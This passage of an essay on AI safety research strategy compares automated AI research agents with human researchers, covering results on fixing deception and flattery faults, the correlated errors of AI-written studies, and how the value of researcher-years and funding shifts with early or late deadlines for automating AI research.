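None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive within such a budget.

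Automated safety research gives similar results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattering users. The agents invented training methods, tested them and shared the results. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

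The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results, which the researchers could not do, and because their final score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents weren't merely exploiting the scores.

The task in Wen and colleagues' experiment was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Nine AI agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents therefore made great progress on the original problem but, so far, very little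 on improving production models, which matters more to AI developers.

When a problem is well defined and solutions can be scored quickly and reliably, a unit of AI effort now contributes at least as much as a unit of expert effort, at a small fraction of the cost. The additive model fits this kind of work, so an early human researcher-year spent on it will soon be a small part of a very large total.

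There is a further problem when the research is meant to show whether an AI system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI-written studies will tend to share errors, because the systems behind them share training data and often the same weights. A standard statistical formula shows how much this could matter. If n studies have errors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, their average is only as precise as that of

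n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent studies. With a correlation of just 0.01, a million studies are worth 100. This applies to weighing evidence and not to inventing methods, where one success among a million attempts may be enough.

### Choosing the questions

In all these experiments, people had already chosen the problem and decided how to measure progress. Models do less well at those tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree. The best model matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, and most models did little better than the 50% expected by chance. The estimated figure for another researcher was 77%.

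Running more agents may not close this gap. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research that human communities went on to do. The proposals fell well short, and results levelled off below the human level even with up to 17 times as many agents. The test is biased against AI, because a good idea that no human group pursued earns no credit. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people are still pivotal to AI-assisted research on new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas.

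Chen and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But every run began with a survey of the published literature, so both groups built on earlier human research. In a separate trial on flattery, agents without the survey closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% for agents that had it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance. In the main runs on flattery, 98% of the agents' methods built on a technique that human researchers had published in 2023. New human direction may add little to such work even when the agents depend heavily on older human research.

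This suggests a mixed model, which adds human and AI effort on executing research, then multiplies the sum by the effort spent on direction, such as choosing questions, concepts and measures. Let D be human effort on direction, E human effort on execution, and A the AI effort on execution, so that cumulative effort is proportional to D(E + A). Suppose the 10,000 human researcher-years consist of 2,000 on direction and 8,000 on execution, and AI adds a million to execution. One more researcher-year is then worth k/2,000 on direction and k/1,008,000 on execution, or about 500 times more on direction.

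Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, reaches a similar practical conclusion. He expects AI to take over experimental safety research before conceptual research, and he counts the design of tests and measures as conceptual. Deciding what experiments should measure therefore becomes a higher priority if experimental labour is likely to be abundant. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, recommends that funders shift from mainly paying people to implement experiments to investing in researchers with good judgement.

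The advantage lasts only as long as AI systems are poor at direction. If they contributed the equivalent of 100,000 researcher-years to it, one more human researcher-year on direction would be worth k/102,000 instead of k/2,000, a 51-fold fall. Africa wrote in March 2026 that AI would not substantially automate this kind of judgement within 18 months. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith hopes that a huge amount of automated work that people can check by experiment or formal proof would help to automate the conceptual part safely. If that happened well before the deadline, the additive model would apply to nearly all research, and early work on direction would lose most of its value too.

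### Whether early deadlines are neglected

In a January 2026 note, Forethought asked whether early deadlines are a better target because they are neglected, leaving aside how likely they are. The note compared three dates for full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

Later automation gives people more time to build up money, staff and understanding. In Forethought's two sets of estimates, the future is also 29% and 54% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 instead of 2027, assuming that AI does not take over, mainly because the risk of a handful of people seizing power is higher in 2027. Aiming at 2027 is therefore better only if a person can reduce the risk of AI takeover in that scenario by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as in the 2035 one. Forethought's note warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed the ranking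 of the dates.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once probably pass that test and should focus on the early date. It thinks funders should focus on a date closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well quickly. For work on making the future better if AI doesn't take over, Forethought tentatively favours 2045.

Logarithmic returns support the advice to researchers. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which includes many AI safety donors and researchers, at 10–25% a year. If cumulative safety effort grew at that rate, it would be 2.1 to 6 times larger in 2035 than in 2027. A researcher-year in 2027 would then reduce risk by 2.1 to 6 times as much as one in 2035, which is well above the threshold.

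The curve alone gives less support to the advice to funders. Money earning 7% a year from 2027 buys 1.7 times as much in 2035, so spending for 2027 is still more valuable on either set of estimates if the field grows by more than about 13% a year. The argument for waiting until 2035 has to depend on the difficulty of spending large sums quickly, or on what money will buy later.

AI labour can also overturn the advice to researchers. Suppose human effort will total 10,000 researcher-years by an early deadline and 50,000 by a late one.

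| AI effort | Value of a human researcher-year at the early deadline, relative to the late one |
|---|---|
| None | 5 times |
| Adds 1,000,000 before either deadline | 1.04 times |
| Adds 100,000 before the early deadline and 10,000,000 before the late one | 91 times |
| Multiplies human effort, any amount | 5 times |

If the same large amount of AI labour arrives before either deadline and simply adds to human effort, the early deadline is hardly more neglected than the late one, and the researcher no longer passes Forethought's test. But Forethought expects AI progress near the deadline to be slower if automation comes later, which would leave more time to use AI researchers of roughly human ability. AI labour would then add much more to the total effort before a late deadline than before an early one, so the early deadline would be even more neglected than it looks from human effort alone.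 In that case, the ηg discount on late deadlines has to include the growth of AI effort.

Forethought also counts that longer period as a reason for funders to favour later dates, since paying for AI researchers could absorb a lot of money. Under logarithmic returns, whether a later dollar achieves more depends on what other funders do. Suppose AI makes research m times cheaper and everybody buys it. A dollar then buys m times as much research, but the total is also about m times larger, so each unit is worth 1/m as much and the dollar achieves no more than before. In general, the dollar's value is multiplied by m^(1−η). If research becomes a hundred times cheaper, a late dollar is worth ten times as much if η is 0.5, but only 1% as much if η is 2. Saving money to buy cheap AI labour therefore makes most sense for a funder who expects few others to buy it for safety research, or who thinks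 returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically.
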